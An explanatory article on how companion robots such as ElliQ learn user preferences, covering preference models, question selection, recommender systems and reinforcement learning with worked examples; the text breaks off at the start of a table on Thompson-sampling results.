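# How companion robots learn and adapt to individual users over long-term use

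## Companion robots and what personalising them means

A companion robot is designed for repeated social contact with a person, usually at home or in a care setting. Some look like pets, some look like people, and one of the best known looks like a reading lamp. Many current models also gather information about the person they live with and adapt their behaviour to that person, which engineers call personalisation.

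In the spring of 2023, firefighters on the coast of Washington State set up such a robot for Jan Worrell, a widow in her eighties who lived alone. It was an ElliQ, a tabletop machine with a swivelling head, a screen and a camera, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. Saslow (2026) reports in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* that it greeted her by name and, over the first few days, offered her things that would have suited almost anyone: a game, a joke, a chat. She declined the game and the joke. That June, her son said in OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) that his only worry about the robot was that its makers knew her sleep patterns and the times she got up and went to bed.

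ElliQ uses learned habits of this kind to decide when to speak, as Dor Skuler, a co-founder of the company, told investors at a trade show in January 2026. Before each approach, the robot calculates an "availability score", a rough estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely its owner is to respond, based on what it can observe at that moment and on earlier conversations and habits. It talks if the score is high, and if the score is slightly lower it shifts on the table, pulses its light or puts something on the screen. It also ranks a few dozen health goals, such as sleep, exercise and contact with other people, picks one, and looks for a stored memory to open with. In Skuler's example, the robot asks about the stomach ache that kept its owner awake earlier in the week instead of asking how she slept. It cannot do this on its first day because it has no memories of her yet.

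This account comes from a man who sells robots, and Saslow's own scenes show a change in Worrell more clearly than a change in the machine. In 2023 she corrected a firefighter who called the robot "her". Later she called it "she" herself, and when lightning cut the power she worried mainly about ElliQ. The robot now greets her when she comes home from yoga and asks how it went, but it could do that with a camera and a stock phrase. One pleasant exchange is poor evidence that a robot has learned anything about its owner, so personalisation is better defined by what the robot stores and uses.

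### From robotic pets to a robot for life

Companion robots are closely related to socially assistive robots, which help people through social contact, such as coaching or encouragement, rather than physical work. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one that rolls into a living room in Durham, New Hampshire, several times a day and asks Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with dementia, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it shows him the workout on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose laboratory runs the trial, finds tabletop companions too limited for her purpose, because a caregiver does far more than keep someone company. Still, the categories overlap. ElliQ is a companion robot that also suggests stretches and reminds people to take their medicine.

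The consumer market took off with Sony's robot dog Aibo, released in 1999. The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) still counts it among the popular models. Hospitals and nursing homes used Paro, a robotic seal from a Japanese research institute, as a therapeutic tool. In 2004, Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire proposed a more ambitious robot that would adapt to one household and stay with it for life.

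Dautenhahn (2004), in *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, started from the novelty effect, in which people's early interest in a new robot fades with use. A fixed set of social tricks would not sustain that interest. People also differ in needs, tastes and personality, so "one and the same robot will not fit all people". Her model for a better robot was the dog. A puppy does most of its social learning in a critical period that ends at about 16 weeks, and a livestock-guarding dog that spends those weeks among sheep will treat sheep as its main companions for life. Later training can modify the dog's character, but the basic patterns stay.

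Dautenhahn translated this into three stages. First, researchers study how a robot's looks and behaviour affect people's attitudes to it, a task she expected never to be complete. Trainers then socialise a prototype in the laboratory and fix its default settings, producing different "breeds" of robot. She doubted that buyers would put as much work into a robot as into a puppy. Finally, a household chooses a breed and takes a robot home, where it learns to tell family members apart and adjusts its defaults from experience, so two robots that were identical when they left the laboratory would gradually come to behave differently.

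Dautenhahn did not have such a robot to demonstrate, and the analogy with dogs fails in an important respect. A puppy's period for social learning ends, but she wanted the robot to keep learning for life, because children grow up and tasks change. She also wanted it to have a stable personality, because people get along by predicting one another and do not want to work out a friend's character again at every meeting. Anyone who builds a robot of this kind therefore has to decide how much of it may change.

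Several companies now advertise companion robots that adapt to their users, though the claims described here are the makers' own. Familiar Machines & Magic (2026), led by Colin Angle, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, unveiled a furry four-legged robot in May 2026. The company says that its "Familiars" remember interactions, develop a distinct personality and keep learning throughout life with the people around them, and that the AI runs mainly on the robot itself. Banino (2026) reports in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that the makers also say a Familiar learns a household's routines, feelings and moods. Co-founder Ira Renfrew gives the example of a robot that notices someone has sat disengaged for a long time and comes over to invite them to move. The company expects to start selling in 2027, so buyers cannot yet test these claims.

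The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH (2026) makes larger claims for its U1, a life-size humanoid that costs from 119,800 yuan and had more than 13,000 orders by its launch on June 30. According to UBTECH, the robot recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy and has a lasting memory called the Agent Memory OS. The business site KrASIA reports the company's explanation that the robot uses this memory to continuously record changes in the user's condition and can decide for itself when to step in. UBTECH announced the accuracy figure without describing the test behind it. Recognising that a person looks sad at one moment adds to the robot's knowledge of that person only if the robot stores the observation and uses it later.

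Japanese makers promise less personalisation. The Straits Times reports that Sharp's new Poketomo, a palm-sized robot meerkat due in December 2026, talks to its users in a frank and unpretentious way. Its designers gave it that personality, which doesn't imply that it learns about its owner. Casio's Moflin, a robot pet, apparently grows more expressive the more people pet and hug it.

### Customisation, adaptation, personalisation

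All these robots change or vary in some way. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish these changes by who starts them, how they come about, and whether they rely on a lasting model of the individual. Customisation is any change the user sets explicitly, such as choosing a voice. Adaptation is any change the robot makes in response to its situation, with or without a model of the individual. Personalisation is adaptation based on a user model, the robot's lasting, updated representation of one person's preferences, traits, habits and abilities.

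A robot may speak softly because of adaptation, customisation or personalisation. One robot adapts by lowering its voice on its own when its microphone detects a noisy room. When the noise stops, it returns to its normal volume and stores nothing about the change. (This example comes from Andriella and colleagues, and raising its voice would equally count as adaptation.) A second robot has been customised, because its owner turned the volume down last month and the setting will stay until she changes it. Only the third robot has personalised its voice. Nobody has ever given it an instruction about volume, but over several weeks its owner moved away when it was loud and answered more often when it was quiet, so it now estimates that she likes quiet.

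The second and third robots both keep a lasting record of what the owner wants, so storage alone does not distinguish them. But the owner entered the second robot's record herself, while the third robot had to infer its own. It may have inferred wrongly, for example if a grandchild was asleep in the next room for most of those weeks. The owner may also not know that the estimate exists, whereas she almost certainly knows about a dial she turned.

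As Andriella and colleagues point out, customisation leaves users to configure the robot themselves, which is hard for people who lack time, confidence or technical skill. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, Intuition Robotics built ElliQ for people who may not be comfortable with smartphones or complicated menus, and a robot with dozens of settings would be hard for them to use. Dautenhahn had already connected her proposal to a similar, older dispute in software design. Pattie Maes favoured programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf, while Ben Shneiderman objected that such programs take control away from people and make computers unpredictable. Dautenhahn saw a range of possible designs between the two, with different choices for different uses.

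Real robots mix them, and Andriella and colleagues treat their terms as regions on a continuum. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes how ElliQ's users choose their own health goals and name people for the robot to contact about their progress. This is customisation, but the same robot also estimates when users are available from habits it has learned. A single remark can be both an instruction and something to learn from. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old who has had an ElliQ for about four years, sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while. A robot could just obey for an hour, or it could also record the remark as evidence about how he likes his afternoons.

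Moflin may not count as personalised. It grows more expressive with petting, which requires some record of past petting, but that record could be just a count of strokes from anyone who picked it up. Unless the robot links the strokes to one person, it has adapted to handling in general and has no model of its owner.

*M2HRI* (2026) presents a system for robots that run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and compares such robots with and without long-term memory. The results suggest that users can tell the difference. Robots without long-term memory kept the current session in working memory and gave coherent answers, but they were impersonal. Long-term memory clearly improved recall and the robots' grasp of users' preferences, but did less for how natural the conversation felt.

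### From input to behaviour

Andriella and colleagues break personalisation into a chain of input, model and output. The input is what the robot observes, including task performance, behaviour ranging from a passing smile to a daily routine, and fairly stable facts such as the person's language. It also includes explicit feedback, meaning the ratings, choices, corrections or instructions that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback consists of signals that the robot reads from behaviour, such as gaze, distance, touch or time spent, which the person did not offer as feedback. Niemiec's request for peace is explicit feedback. If he had just left the room, the robot would have had to infer why.

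The robot uses the input to build or revise its user model. Andriella and colleagues sort the model's contents into preferences, broader profiles (such as personality) and habits. The model becomes more detailed with repeated contact and covers more subjects when conversation is open-ended. However, a model that covers everything from sleep to old friendships is harder to keep reliable than one that covers a single exercise programme.

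Personalisation changes what the robot does, and often its interaction style: its tone, volume, distance and initiative, and how far it challenges or soothes the user. These changes may well have a stronger effect coming from a physical body than they would on a screen. The user model can be separate from the software that controls movement. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), from the robot maker Astribot, describes a system that keeps preferences, plans and past tasks in an upper layer of software that reasons about requests, while software closer to each robot handles maps, sensor data and movement. The upper layer can use a stored preference to choose which item to fetch, and the robot picks it up using its general grasping skill, so the arm doesn't need retraining when the owner's preferences change.

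The owner's response to the robot's behaviour, or the lack of one, gives the robot new input that it can use to revise its model. When a robot learns by trial and error, engineers describe this loop with terms from machine learning. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its behaviour in each situation, and the reward is the number it learns to maximise.

An invented example shows how the two fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the owner responds if the robot speaks now, which is roughly what an availability score estimates. Suppose the designer awards 1 point for a response, takes away 3 for an unwelcome interruption, and gives 0 for keeping quiet. Speaking then earns on average

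*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points, which is more than zero only when *p* is above 0.75. The best policy is to speak when the score is over 75 and otherwise stay quiet. If the designer had made an interruption cost only 1 point, the threshold would drop to 50, and the same owner would live with a chattier robot. Her habits have not changed at all. The difference comes from somebody's decision about how bad it is to interrupt her, and she may never learn that anyone made it.

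The robot also has to estimate *p*. Suppose it has spoken to its owner on two evenings and got no answer. If it always follows its best current estimate, which engineers call exploitation, it may never speak in the evening again, and so never learn that she had visitors both times. Exploration means trying an option that looks worse at present in order to learn more about it, so the owner will sometimes hear jokes she did not want. Andriella and colleagues treat the choice between exploration and exploitation as part of the robot's continuous self-monitoring, in which it should detect when recent behaviour contradicts the user model, and then ask the person or revise the model.

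The choice is hardest during the cold start, the period when the robot has too little data on a user to predict what she likes. It can explore a great deal and risk being a nuisance, or it can rely on assumptions about people of her age and situation, which Andriella and colleagues warn may be stereotypes. Dautenhahn's laboratory stage was an early way to address this problem, since a robot that arrives with sensible defaults has less to learn by trying things out on its owner.

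## What counts as a preference, and how a robot infers one

Sensible defaults work only where they match what a robot's owner prefers. To learn where they don't, the robot needs evidence of her preferences. "Preference" can mean at least four things: what she says she wants, what she chooses, what makes her comfortable in the moment, and what she would endorse after thinking it over.

A hypothetical user, a woman recovering from a fall, spends ten minutes with her robot after supper. On the first day she tells it to go through her balance exercises every evening. When it offers her the exercises or a quiz, she chooses the quiz five nights out of six. She is most at ease when the robot is quiet and the radio is on. A month later she talks it over with her physiotherapist and settles on exercises three evenings a week, with some nagging, and none on days when her knee hurts.

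The robot would exercise with her every night if it went by her instruction, run quizzes if it went by her choices, and sit in silence if it went by her comfort. She gave the instruction before she knew how tired she would be after supper. Her choices reflect that tiredness, and her comfort has little to do with whether she will manage the stairs in spring. Her considered answer probably deserves the most weight here, though she gave it to a physiotherapist she may have wanted to please, and a robot seldom hears such an answer. For the volume of a greeting, comfort in the moment is nearly all that matters. Any of the four may change over the months, sometimes because of the robot.

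Learning methods mostly ignore the differences between what a user chooses, says, feels and would endorse. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) define a preference as a hidden function that gives every robot behaviour a number, higher for behaviours the user likes better. They estimate this function from how she ranks the behaviours the robot shows her. The result fits her choices, but it captures what she says, feels or would endorse only where these agree with her choices.

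### What the evidence reveals

Ratings are quick to give and easy to store, but people use scales differently. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) point out in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* that a word like "slow" means different things to different users. Politeness can also inflate ratings. An owner may give every greeting five out of five because the robot seems to be trying, or because the daughter who paid for it is sitting next to her.

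Asking a user to choose between two greetings avoids the problem of scale, since she only has to compare one with the other. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) notes that each answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. She may also dislike both options, and a tired person may just press the nearer button.

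Corrections give the robot more information. When someone tells it to back off or pushes its arm aside, it learns that something was wrong and roughly which way to change. What people leave uncorrected is harder to interpret. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to her. If the robot takes the lesson at face value, it may conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee passing near her, when she was just busy with something else.

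Spoken comments can include reasons, which matter because the same complaint can call for different remedies. Shankar and colleagues discuss the reaction "that scared me, it's too fast!" A user may want a slower robot because her body cannot respond in time, or because she needs to feel safe. In the second case, more distance might help just as much, but a robot that took the comment literally would slow down whenever it approached.

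Touch, gaze, withdrawal and task performance cost the owner no effort, and the robot can collect them all day. Unfortunately they are ambiguous. Stroking a robot usually suggests affection, but a hand on its back may also be steadying its owner. Gaze shows attention, and people look at things that worry them as well as things they enjoy. Someone who leaves the room may be tired of the robot or may have heard the kettle. If she completes more exercises with a stern coach, this shows that sternness works, which she might endorse on reflection while disliking every minute of it. (Robots can also read bodily signals such as heart rate, which have similar problems.)

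Combining sources of evidence helps when their errors differ. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that watched people do their part of a shared task, such as making pizza, and inferred the order of steps they liked and how many items they wanted in the shared space. It combined this evidence with button presses by maximum likelihood, choosing the preference values that made everything it had observed most probable.

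A robot can also learn what matters to people from the options they explore while customising it. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler (2025) used the options that 25 people explored while designing signals for a small robot called Kuri to learn which features of its behaviour mattered to users. Dennler then evaluated those features with 42 other people. The reasoning is that people explore what interests them and skip what doesn't. Exploration shows that a feature matters to someone, but not which version of it they prefer. For example, a person who tries twelve sounds evidently cares about sound, but may dislike most of the ones they tried.

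### From four choices to a number

Suppose the robot has a quiet greeting and a loud one. It tries both on four occasions, asks each time which was better, and its owner picks the quiet one three times. The usual way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference *d* between the two utilities:

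*P*(quiet) = exp(*u*₁) / (exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *u*₁ − *u*₂.

If she likes both equally, *d* is 0 and the probability is one half. As *d* grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it, so the model allows that she may sometimes choose the option she likes less. Rearranging the formula shows that *d* is the logarithm of the odds. If she chose one option three times and the other once, the estimated odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate is *d* = ln 3, about 1.1.

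Her choices reveal only the difference between the two utilities, and the estimate of that difference depends on how consistently she answers. The version that Zhou and Biyik use multiplies the utilities by a factor β, which is high for careful answerers and low for erratic ones. With β at 2, the same four answers imply a difference of only 0.55. From these choices alone, the robot cannot tell whether she has a strong preference and answers carelessly or has a mild one and answers carefully.

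Four trials also leave the estimate very uncertain. Its standard error is √(1/3 + 1/1), or about 1.15, which gives a rough 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.4. That corresponds to her picking the quiet greeting anywhere from 24% to 97% of the time. Someone with no preference, choosing by coin flip, would have a 5 in 8 chance of picking the same greeting at least three times in four trials. If the robot starts by treating every choice probability as equally likely, these four answers still leave a 19% chance that its owner prefers the loud greeting.

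With 30 quiet choices out of 40, the estimate would again be 1.1, but the interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.8. This assumes the answers are independent, and four answers from one morning when she had a headache would be weak evidence about other mornings. If she had picked the quiet greeting all four times, the formula would have given an infinite difference. Robots therefore usually start from a prior, a spread of plausible values that each answer narrows.

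A robot cannot test every pair of behaviours, so most methods describe a behaviour by a few features, such as volume, speed and distance, and learn a weight for each. The behaviour's utility is the weighted sum of its features. Because behaviours share features, the robot can learn something about reminders from an answer about greetings. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a fast, silent robot because it startles her. They present this as a case of intransitivity, in which preferences run in a circle. A simpler reading is that speed and silence interact, which a weighted sum misses unless the designer adds a feature for the combination.

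### Choosing what to ask

Because a robot learns so little from each answer, engineers have worked hard on choosing the questions. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had robots pick whichever question was expected to eliminate the most candidate preferences, a method called volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that this method can choose questions that are too hard to answer. If a robot knows only that its user likes some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal has it ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the possibilities, but she can't tell the two speeds apart. The researchers also proved that showing the user two identical movements counts as a perfect question by this measure.

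Their replacement is information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer minus the user's own uncertainty when answering. For example, suppose the robot thinks its user is equally likely to prefer quiet or loud greetings.

- It could offer two nearly identical greetings. The robot cannot predict her answer, which counts as 1 bit of uncertainty, but she would be guessing too, which is another 1 bit. The gain is zero.
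- It could offer a pleasant greeting and a fire alarm. She would answer with confidence, but the robot already knows what she would say, so the gain is again zero.
- It could offer a murmur and a shout. If she follows her taste 95% of the time, her own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, while the robot's is still 1 bit. The gain is 0.71 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in simulations and 12 using a real robot arm on wheels. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. A separate refinement lets the user answer "About Equal", which the model treats as evidence that the difference between the options is too small for her to notice.

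A robot can frustrate a user even when its questions are easy to answer. The most informative options it can show her are those that its current estimate of her preferences scores equally. Dennler and colleagues show that, as the estimate approaches her real preferences, these options also score close to zero on those real preferences. She therefore sees a series of mediocre suggestions even though the robot's estimate is improving. An alternative called CMA-ES samples new behaviours around the current best guess and moves the guess towards those she ranks highest. The suggestions improve, but they often look so alike that she struggles to rank them.

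Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their method samples many behaviours around the best guess, sorts them into clusters, and shows one from the centre of each, so the options stay good but look different. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used all three methods to teach a tabletop robot called Blossom to look happy, sad or angry, and to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon. Participants rated how well the robot seemed to adapt on a scale from 0 to 8. The combined method scored 5.18, compared with 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for pure information gain, and participants ranked it first overall. In simulations, however, information gain estimated preferences more accurately when there were four or eight features, though not when there were 16 or 32. The combined method may therefore be slightly less accurate for a robot learning only a few settings, even though users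 prefer it.

Merker and colleagues aim the robot's questions at whatever the user neglected while teaching. Their robot keeps what it learned about the features the user attended to, discards its conclusions about the others, and asks about those instead. It also tells the user which feature it is unsure of. In a study with 12 people, both the targeting and the explanations made the learned behaviour more accurate after ten questions, and the explanations made the questions easier and less tiring to answer. Yet participants had no clear preference for the explanations. One liked knowing what to attend to, while another preferred to balance the features without that guidance, which is closer to how people judge a robot in daily life. In simulations where only one feature needed clearing up, explanations helped at first but then made the robot's estimate worse, because the answers no longer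 showed how that feature should be weighed against the others.

Researchers need a known preference to score the robot's accuracy against, so some studies assign one. Merker and colleagues told participants to want an upright mug, close to the table and away from both the laptop and the person. *CRED* (2026), which tests another way of generating questions, also used its instructions to define a correct answer. These studies therefore measured how well the robot recovered a preference participants were given, rather than one of their own. Dennler and colleagues let people follow their own taste, so they had to rely on what participants reported about the robot.

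### What the questions cost

Shankar and colleagues measured how burdensome it was for ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to state their preferences. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal, and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and open comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Comparing every pair of configurations would have required 153 choices, but participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped the session after half an hour. One participant went straight on to the open comments, still exhausted from the comparisons, and reported enough effort and frustration there to shift the group's average. This suggests that fatigue from one method can affect the answers to the next.

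Choosing questions well reduces how many an owner must answer, though perhaps not by enough. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. Selecting questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and a newer method called Boundary Lookahead reduced it to 413. At the pace of Shankar's participants, 413 comparisons would take about five hours. Most household preferences are surely simpler than the ones in that simulation, but an owner would have to fit the questions into her day. Zhou and Biyik extend information gain to neural networks, which can represent more complicated preferences than a weighted sum can, by tracking uncertainty in a small part of the network. They tested their method on standard simulated benchmarks, so we don't know how well it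 would work with a tired owner.

The robot also needs to know when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that, under their assumptions, the robot should stop once every question's penalty exceeds its gain. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information justifies, much as someone had to set the penalty for an interruption.

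That calculation changes when a robot stays for months. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), which studies software agents that carry out tasks on the web, identifies preferences that are never worth asking about for the current task alone but become worth asking about when the answers can be reused. Suppose asking someone how she likes to be woken irritates her for 20 seconds, and knowing the answer spares her the equivalent of 5 seconds of irritation each morning. A robot that considers only tomorrow will never ask, but over a month the benefit is more than seven times the irritation of being asked.

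### Borrowing from other people

A robot can ask a user fewer questions if it already knows which preferences tend to occur together in other people. Online shops and film services use this idea in recommender systems, software that uses the records of many users to predict which items a person will like. Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, propose building such a system into social robots to predict which actions a user will like.

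The long-term model uses collaborative filtering. It gives every user and every action a short list of numbers, and predicts the user's response by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If an owner's list is (0.9, 0.2) and a quiz's list is (1, 0), the predicted response is 0.9. The software adjusts the numbers until the predictions match all users' recorded feedback as closely as possible, so people who responded alike tend to end up with similar lists.

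After each interaction, the short-term model computes a new list from the owner's previous list, the robot's last action and her response. If she turns down three jokes this morning, the robot can tell fewer jokes this afternoon while its long-term model still records that she likes them. Huang and colleagues also attach descriptions to actions, such as their purpose and whether they use speech or gesture. With these, the robot might work out that she doesn't mind jokes but is tired of being talked to.

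A film service usually shows a ranked list and sees what the user picks, but a robot usually carries out only its top choice and gets a response to that alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robot keep the rest of its ranking, so that a remark like "can you do cleaning first?" counts in favour of cleaning. They also suggest reducing the bias towards what the robot already does by dividing the weight of each response by the probability that the robot would choose that action. If it plays music on 90% of evenings and offers puzzles on 10%, each response to a puzzle counts nine times as much as a response to music, so a single bad evening with a puzzle has a large effect.

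The proposal includes formulas and use cases but no trial with users. It also only partly solves the cold-start problem. For a new owner, Huang and colleagues would begin with widely shared norms and the preferences of similar groups, perhaps add an interview, and have the robot learn the rest through exploration. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which tests a proactive text assistant, suggests the limits of starting from other people's preferences. Learning from a population identified the dimensions on which preferences commonly vary, such as timing, autonomy and communication style, but could not fully determine how each person wanted them applied. A robot can therefore start with the information that people differ over interruptions, but it must still learn how its own owner feels about them.

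Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, put the recommender idea to a test. Their system predicts how appropriate a given person will find a robot's action in a given scene, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation in a living room with people in it. In simplified form:

score = (*p* × (*q* + *h*) + *h*) · *r* + offsets

Here *p* is the person's list of numbers, *q* is a list for the scene learned from everyone's ratings, *h* is a list computed from the scene's visible contents, and *r* is a list for the action. The sign × multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the dot does the same and then adds the results. The person's list sets how much each aspect of a scene counts for them, so one rater may react strongly to whatever distinguishes scenes with children. The system can borrow from other people's ratings because all raters share the scene and action lists. When someone has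 given only a few ratings, it needs to estimate only their own short list and offset. The second *h* is the same for everybody and steadies the prediction while *p* is still a poor guess.

Ozbey and colleagues added StARS to five models on one dataset and six on another, and compared each with its original version, which took only the scene as input.

| | MannersDB+ (household tasks) | SocNav1 (navigation) |
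|---|---|---|
| Raters | 444 | 12 |
| Annotations | 9,238 | 9,280 |
| Average per rater | 21 | 773 |
| Correlation with actual ratings, scene only | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Correlation with StARS | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Error of the best model, without and with StARS | 1.26 and 1.09 (root mean square) | 0.018 and 0.013 (mean square) |

Every model showed a statistically significant improvement on both datasets. On navigation, a model that ignored who was rating already came close to people's judgements, which left little to personalise. On household tasks, the scene explained only about a tenth of the variation in ratings, and StARS raised that to nearly a third. People seem to differ far more about whether a robot should vacuum during a party than about how it should move past them, though 12 raters are too few to be sure.

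Part of the gain may not reflect differences in preference. One of the offsets represents how generous a rater is overall, which corrects for the person who gives everything five out of five. It improves the predicted ratings, but it adds the same amount to every action, so it can't change which action the robot would choose for that person. The error and correlation figures combine this effect with real differences in preference. They don't measure how often StARS would pick the action a given user likes best, which matters more for a robot in the home.

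The test also didn't involve new users. Ozbey and colleagues split the annotations at random, with 80% for training, so the system had already trained on about 17 annotations from a typical MannersDB+ rater before predicting the rest. When they trained on smaller fractions of the data, accuracy rose fastest over the first additions, which is encouraging for sparse feedback. But they reduced everyone's data at once, whereas a new owner would join a system trained on plenty of data from other people and none from her. For robots in real use, they suggest starting from ratings like these and then adjusting each person's numbers based on when she corrects or interrupts the robot.

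## Learning from a person's reactions by trial and error

A companion robot can learn from its owner's reactions even if she never rates, corrects or interrupts it. It can turn reactions such as leaning in, stepping back, continuing to talk or leaving the room into a score. It then varies its behaviour slightly and keeps the variations that score better. This is called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) sorts the field's studies by algorithm and by how each one builds its reward. The choice of reward can completely change what the robot learns.

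### Small changes to every setting

A robot can stand at any distance from its owner and speak at any speed, so it cannot try every value. Policy gradient learning estimates how to change these settings to increase the reward, then adjusts them slightly in that direction. In *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Kohl and Stone (2004) used the version below to teach Sony's Aibo to walk. After about three hours, in which people only changed the batteries, the robots had the fastest walk then known for an Aibo.

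The method represents the robot's behaviour as a vector, an ordered list with one number for each setting. Each round of learning has five steps.

1. Before each trial, the robot raises each setting by a small fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it alone, choosing at random.
2. It behaves that way for the length of the trial and records the reward.
3. After several trials, it takes one setting at a time, sorts the trials by whether that setting was raised, lowered or unchanged, and averages the reward in each group.
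4. If the unchanged group has the best average, the setting stays where it is. Otherwise the robot subtracts the average for "lowered" from the average for "raised".
5. The differences for all the settings form a new vector, which points towards better values. The robot scales it to a fixed length, adds it to the current settings and begins another round.

In a made-up example of one round, a robot talks to its owner from 80 cm away and meets her gaze 60% of the time. Over six conversations, it varies the distance by 10 cm and the eye contact by 10 percentage points, and gets a reward between 0 and 100 for each conversation.

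| Conversation | Distance | Eye contact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cm | 70% | 62 |
| 2 | 90 cm | 50% | 70 |
| 3 | 80 cm | 60% | 58 |
| 4 | 80 cm | 50% | 60 |
| 5 | 70 cm | 60% | 44 |
| 6 | 70 cm | 70% | 40 |

The average reward is 66 at 90 cm, 59 at 80 cm and 42 at 70 cm. Subtracting the average at 70 cm from the average at 90 cm gives 66 − 42 = 24, so the robot should back off. For eye contact, the averages are 51 at 70%, 51 at 60% and 65 at 50%, which gives 51 − 65 = −14, so it should look at her less. The vector (24, −14) has a length of about 27.8. If the designer sets the full step to the size of one trial change, the robot moves back 24/27.8 of 10 cm, or about 9 cm, and reduces eye contact by about 5 percentage points. It starts the next round at 89 cm and 55%.

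Each conversation gives evidence about both settings, so the robot doesn't need separate trials for each. But it can confuse their effects. Both conversations with 50% eye contact took place at 80 or 90 cm, not at 70 cm, where the owner was least comfortable, so the robot attributes some of the effect of distance to low eye contact. Random variation evens this out over many trials, but six are too few. The method also searches only near its current settings, so it may settle on a fairly good distance and never discover that the owner would much rather talk from across the room.

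### Reading comfort from gaze and movement

Two people in conversation also adjust their distance and eye contact to avoid discomfort. Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues describe this as "mostly subconscious", and they wanted a robot to adjust too. In their 2005 paper, *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, they applied the walking algorithm to a robot's social behavior. The vector held the distances the robot kept from people, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements.

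*Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2008 paper by Mitsunaga and colleagues, describes a pilot study with twelve people in which the robot's reward came from what the researchers call "minute body signals". The reward rose with the share of time a person spent looking at the robot and fell the more they shifted about. The robot could therefore collect a score even from people who couldn't have said what was bothering them. The researchers report that the robot adapted to individual preferences on its own. A robot that coached stroke patients through exercises later used the same algorithm.

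The robot was maximising gaze and stillness, which are stand-ins for comfort. Some errors in such a reward do little harm. A restless person scores low at every distance, but the algorithm compares one distance with another, so her restlessness cancels out. If she gets tired during the session, later trials score worse, but the random order spreads that loss over all the settings. Errors are harmful when they depend on the setting itself. For example, a person may stare at a robot and keep still because it is standing too close. The reward would then rise as she became less comfortable, and further learning would make the robot's behaviour worse.

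### Choosing from a short menu

Many of a robot's choices are between separate options, such as telling a joke, giving a quiz or staying silent, and bandit methods handle these. They are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because the robot is like a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next without knowing their payouts. After each choice, the robot sees only the reward for the option it chose, not what the others would have earned. A contextual bandit also takes the circumstances into account, such as the time of day. *Contextual Bandits for Resource-Constrained Devices using Probabilistic Learning* (2026) mentions robot-assisted feeding as one use.

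Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, dates from 1933. For each option, the robot keeps a distribution of plausible success rates, which narrows as evidence comes in. Before acting, it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose a quiet greeting has got a reply three times out of four and a loud one once out of three. If the robot began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it has a one-in-six chance of choosing the loud greeting next time. With ten times as much evidence in the same proportions, it would almost never do so. The robot therefore explores less as it becomes more certain, without needing a separate rule for when to stop exploring.

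Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested this method in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, over more than 1,400 encounters. Their robot, a 28 cm humanoid called Sota, gave directions and chatted. It had six ways of speaking, combining three speeds (slow, normal or fast) with two levels of detail (brief or detailed). Sota adapted to the mall's visitors as a group rather than to individuals, but the experiment isolates the effect of the reward unusually well because the researchers ran the same robot with the same six options under three definitions of success.

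| What counted as success | Style the robot used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
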